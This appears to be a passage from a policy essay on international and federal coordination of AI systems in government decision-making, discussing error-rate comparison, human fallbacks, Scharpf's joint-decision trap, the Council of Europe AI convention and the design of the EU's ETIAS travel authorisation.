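Suppose the share of disability decisions overturned on appeal rises from 4% to 7% after a country hands them to an AI system. A change in the law in the same year may have caused part of the rise. If a neighbour changed its law in a similar way but left the decisions to officials, and its share rose from 4% to 6%, the AI system probably accounts for about one of the three percentage points. If both countries had handed over the decisions in the same month, nobody could have separated the two causes. Real countries differ in more than one respect,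 so the estimate would be rough, but still better than a guess.

Two countries can usefully compare their error rates only if they count the same things as errors. If one counts a £5 mistake and the other ignores anything below £20 a week, comparing their rates reveals little. Countries therefore have reason to agree on definitions even if they intend to share nothing else.

When countries act separately, they are also more likely to preserve other working ways of making decisions. If every country used the same kind of system and a serious flaw appeared after ten years, a government would struggle to find anyone who remembered another way to do the work. A country that had kept its officials could show other governments how it trained them and how many it needed. Its officials could not take over another country's decisions, since a Danish official does not know Dutch benefits law.

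Countries that act alone repeat each other's work, which hurts small ones most. To show that its system's serious error rate is below 0.1%, Iceland would have to check 3,000 cases without finding a serious error. Germany would need the same number, but it has about 200 times as many inhabitants to pay for the checks. Small countries could share tests of skills that do not depend on national law, such as whether a model reads a scanned bank statement correctly. They would still have to test whether it applies their own rules correctly.

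Another objection is moral. When one country chooses badly and others learn from it, its own claimants are harmed. A country can reduce that harm by going through the stages properly. Joining a common system would not remove it, because a common system can also be a bad choice, and then it harms claimants in every country that joined.

### The joint-decision trap

If adopting a decision requires the consent of many governments, reversing it usually does too. Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) analyses this problem by comparing the joint programmes of Germany's federal and state governments with the European Community. The Community's farm policy produced costly surpluses for years while its members failed to agree on a thorough reform.

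Scharpf's trap arises when the central level can act only if the member governments agree, and their agreement has to be unanimous or nearly so. A government that benefits from the existing policy can then block any change. This is a trap because the old policy continues if the governments cannot agree on a new one. They also find it hard to abolish the unanimity rule, because each would have to give up its own veto.

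Imagine that ten countries unanimously adopt a shared system for deciding applications. A serious flaw comes to light, and each country has a 90% chance of wanting to withdraw the system. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

If seven of the ten votes were enough to withdraw, the chance of withdrawal would be about 99%. Governments bargain with each other, so their votes are not independent, but under a unanimity rule one determined opponent can still block withdrawal. Once the system has started, a country can use the veto that originally protected it from an unwanted system to keep the other nine in.

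If the system expires after five years unless all ten countries renew it, a country that wants to keep it has to persuade the others. But a single country could then end a good system for everyone, or demand a favour for its vote. It is usually better to let each country suspend its own use while the rest carry on. A country that leaves might have to keep supplying its records to the others for a year, so that its departure does not stop their decisions too.

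The same difficulty can protect a safeguard. If ten countries have bound themselves to keep enough officials to decide urgent cases, a minister who wants to save money cannot drop that duty by herself. Governments can therefore make keeping a fallback a joint commitment, so that it is hard to remove, and let each country decide whether to use any particular system, so that it can still switch the software off easily.

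### Three forms of cooperation

| Form | Example | Position in late 2026 | How a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of experience | OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government | At work | It stops taking part |
| Minimum standards | Council of Europe convention on AI | Not in force; one ratification | It gives notice |
| Shared system | ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation | Not operating; launch expected in 2027 | It leaves the common travel area or gets EU law changed |

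The OECD set up its working group under E-Leaders, its network of senior digital government officials. The members say that a shared challenge, "more than any formal mandate", brought them together. The group cannot oblige a government to do anything, so a member can leave without legal consequences. Where states' choices are independent, this kind of exchange is probably all the coordination they need. It could also give states the confidence the assurance game requires, if members let each other watch their fallback drills.

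The group's weakness is that member governments choose what to report. A minister will be more willing to present a successful assistant than a pilot that wrongly refused people. The group could correct for this by asking every member for the same short record of what it tested, how often the system was wrong, what the member stopped, and how long the return to manual work took.

Minimum standards commit a state to more. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, has called for coordinated frameworks between countries as well as limits built into AI agents. The closest existing instrument is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its obligations include ensuring that people significantly affected by an AI system can get enough information to contest its decisions. *Data Governance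 for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the convention's obligations as principles that each country puts into effect through its own law. The convention does not require a country to keep officials who can decide without AI.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October, the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from the 15 member states that have signed.

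*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, gives two possible reasons for the delay. Signing is quick, but ratification can require a vote in parliament and a review of domestic law. Ratification would also create a conference of the parties that would monitor the convention and might gradually turn its broad principles into firmer expectations. The article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal of support. Signatories already have a duty under general treaty law, however, not to defeat the convention's purpose.

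The Emirates have not signed, so the convention would not bind the country whose example worries Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. It would also add little for EU members, since the EU intends to apply it to private companies through the AI Act. It could matter more in countries without such a law.

A party could leave the convention by giving about three months' notice. This keeps a state out of Scharpf's trap, but it also lets a government escape scrutiny when it is most needed. On 1 November 2026 Russia left another Council of Europe treaty, the convention for the prevention of torture. UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports that this ended the treaty committee's mandate to monitor Russian places of detention. Easy exit is riskier in agreements that protect people from the state than in agreements that commit a state to use a system.

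### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, will require travellers who do not need a visa to get permission before they visit any of 30 European countries. The application will cost €20, and permission will last up to three years. ETIAS will make binding decisions about individuals, and its rules divide the work between software and officials in a way that other authorities could copy.

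A central system will compare each application with police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it will grant the authorisation without an official, normally within minutes. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an application with any match goes to one country's national unit, where an official must examine it. If a country supplied the data that produced the match, its unit normally handles the case. This rule is sensible because the official who deals with a doubtful alert then works for the government that can correct it. Other matches go to the unit in the country where the traveller intends to stay first.

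How much the official can decide depends on the type of match. If a database lists the passport as stolen, or contains an alert refusing the traveller entry, she has to refuse. She signs the decision, but the real authority over it belongs to whoever entered the data. If the match comes only from a risk indicator, such as belonging to a group that has often overstayed, the regulation forbids an automatic decision and requires her to assess the traveller's individual case. She also has to record her reasons, and the file shows who made the assessment.

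Software can therefore approve an application alone but cannot refuse one, which is the division suggested above for residence permits. The national units are also the part of ETIAS that resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that understaffed its unit would save money while its neighbours bore part of the risk from careless approvals. That justifies binding each country to do its share of the manual review.

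The system had still not started at the beginning of December 2026. The EU first planned to launch it in November 2023, then in 2024, 2025 and the last quarter of 2026, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the EU gave up the last of these dates in August 2026. In October the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a launch in 2027, but Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* reports that the Commission will set the date only when all the conditions are in place. A newspaper report cited by Narcity says that Poland expects the launch between April and June.

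Starting together normally causes delay. If 30 countries each had an independent 95% chance of being ready on a given day, there would be only about a 21% chance that all of them were ready. ETIAS also has to wait for another shared system, the Entry/Exit System, which records visitors as they cross the border and has itself been delayed.

Once ETIAS is running, no country will be able to abandon it alone and stay in the common travel area. If Spain stopped requiring the authorisation, a traveller without one could land in Madrid and drive to France. An EU member would have to persuade the Commission to propose a change, then win over the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). This is easier than getting unanimous agreement, because no single government can block the change, but a country whose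 complaint others don't share may still find too few allies. Switzerland, which takes part under a separate agreement, could end that agreement, but would lose border-free travel with its neighbours.

More systems are already being linked to ETIAS. On 1 December 2026 the Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed on an app for digital travel documents, which travellers will also be able to use to apply for ETIAS authorisation, according to Prompt Media's *UE pregătește pașaportul digital* (2026). Anyone replacing ETIAS later would also have to adapt the app.

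A country that shares a system with others may be allowed to pause it but not to leave it. UA.News' *ABTA urges Britons not to apply for ETIAS before system launches* reports that border authorities may temporarily suspend the Entry/Exit System at a crossing point if queues grow too long. ETIAS also has a simple fallback. If its central system failed, countries could let people travel without an authorisation for a time, as they do today, because border guards will still check travellers on arrival. Few benefits agencies have such a simple temporary fallback.

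### Federal states as a smaller version

States in a federation face the same choice between separate and joint action, but they share courts and a central government that can provide funding. Because Michigan had its own system, the harm from its automated fraud findings was limited to one state, and it could simply stop them without asking other states. However, nothing guaranteed that other states would learn from the mistake.

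A state can also try something before the rest of the federation. Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has a service that renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, according to Biometric Update. If Abu Dhabi published how often those renewals were wrong, the federal government and the other six emirates could use that evidence in their own decisions. They would need separate evidence about refusals, because an early renewal mostly benefits the holder.

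When members of a federation decide jointly, they can fall into what Scharpf called the joint-decision trap, which he first observed in Germany. The German treaty on broadcasting fee notices avoids it by permitting automation without requiring it.

States in a federation can share a reserve of officials more easily than separate countries. German housing benefit, for example, follows a federal law that state and local offices administer, so an official from Hamburg could decide a claim from Munich with little extra training. Suppose two states each need 100 officials if their system fails, and they agree to supply 50 each to a common reserve. If each official costs €50,000 a year, a state that quietly withdrew its 50 would save €2.5 million a year and could still hope to borrow the other state's 50, but if both withdrew, there would be no reserve.

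The states face a prisoner's dilemma, which the federal government can solve without a treaty by paying for the reserve itself. Alternatively, the states can agree to lend officials only to states that have supplied their share, using a list of names that each side can check. If federal money comes with conditions, they should require tests and a working fallback. Requiring every state to buy the same system would give up the main advantages of having separate states, because they could no longer compare their results and might all lose the system on the same day.
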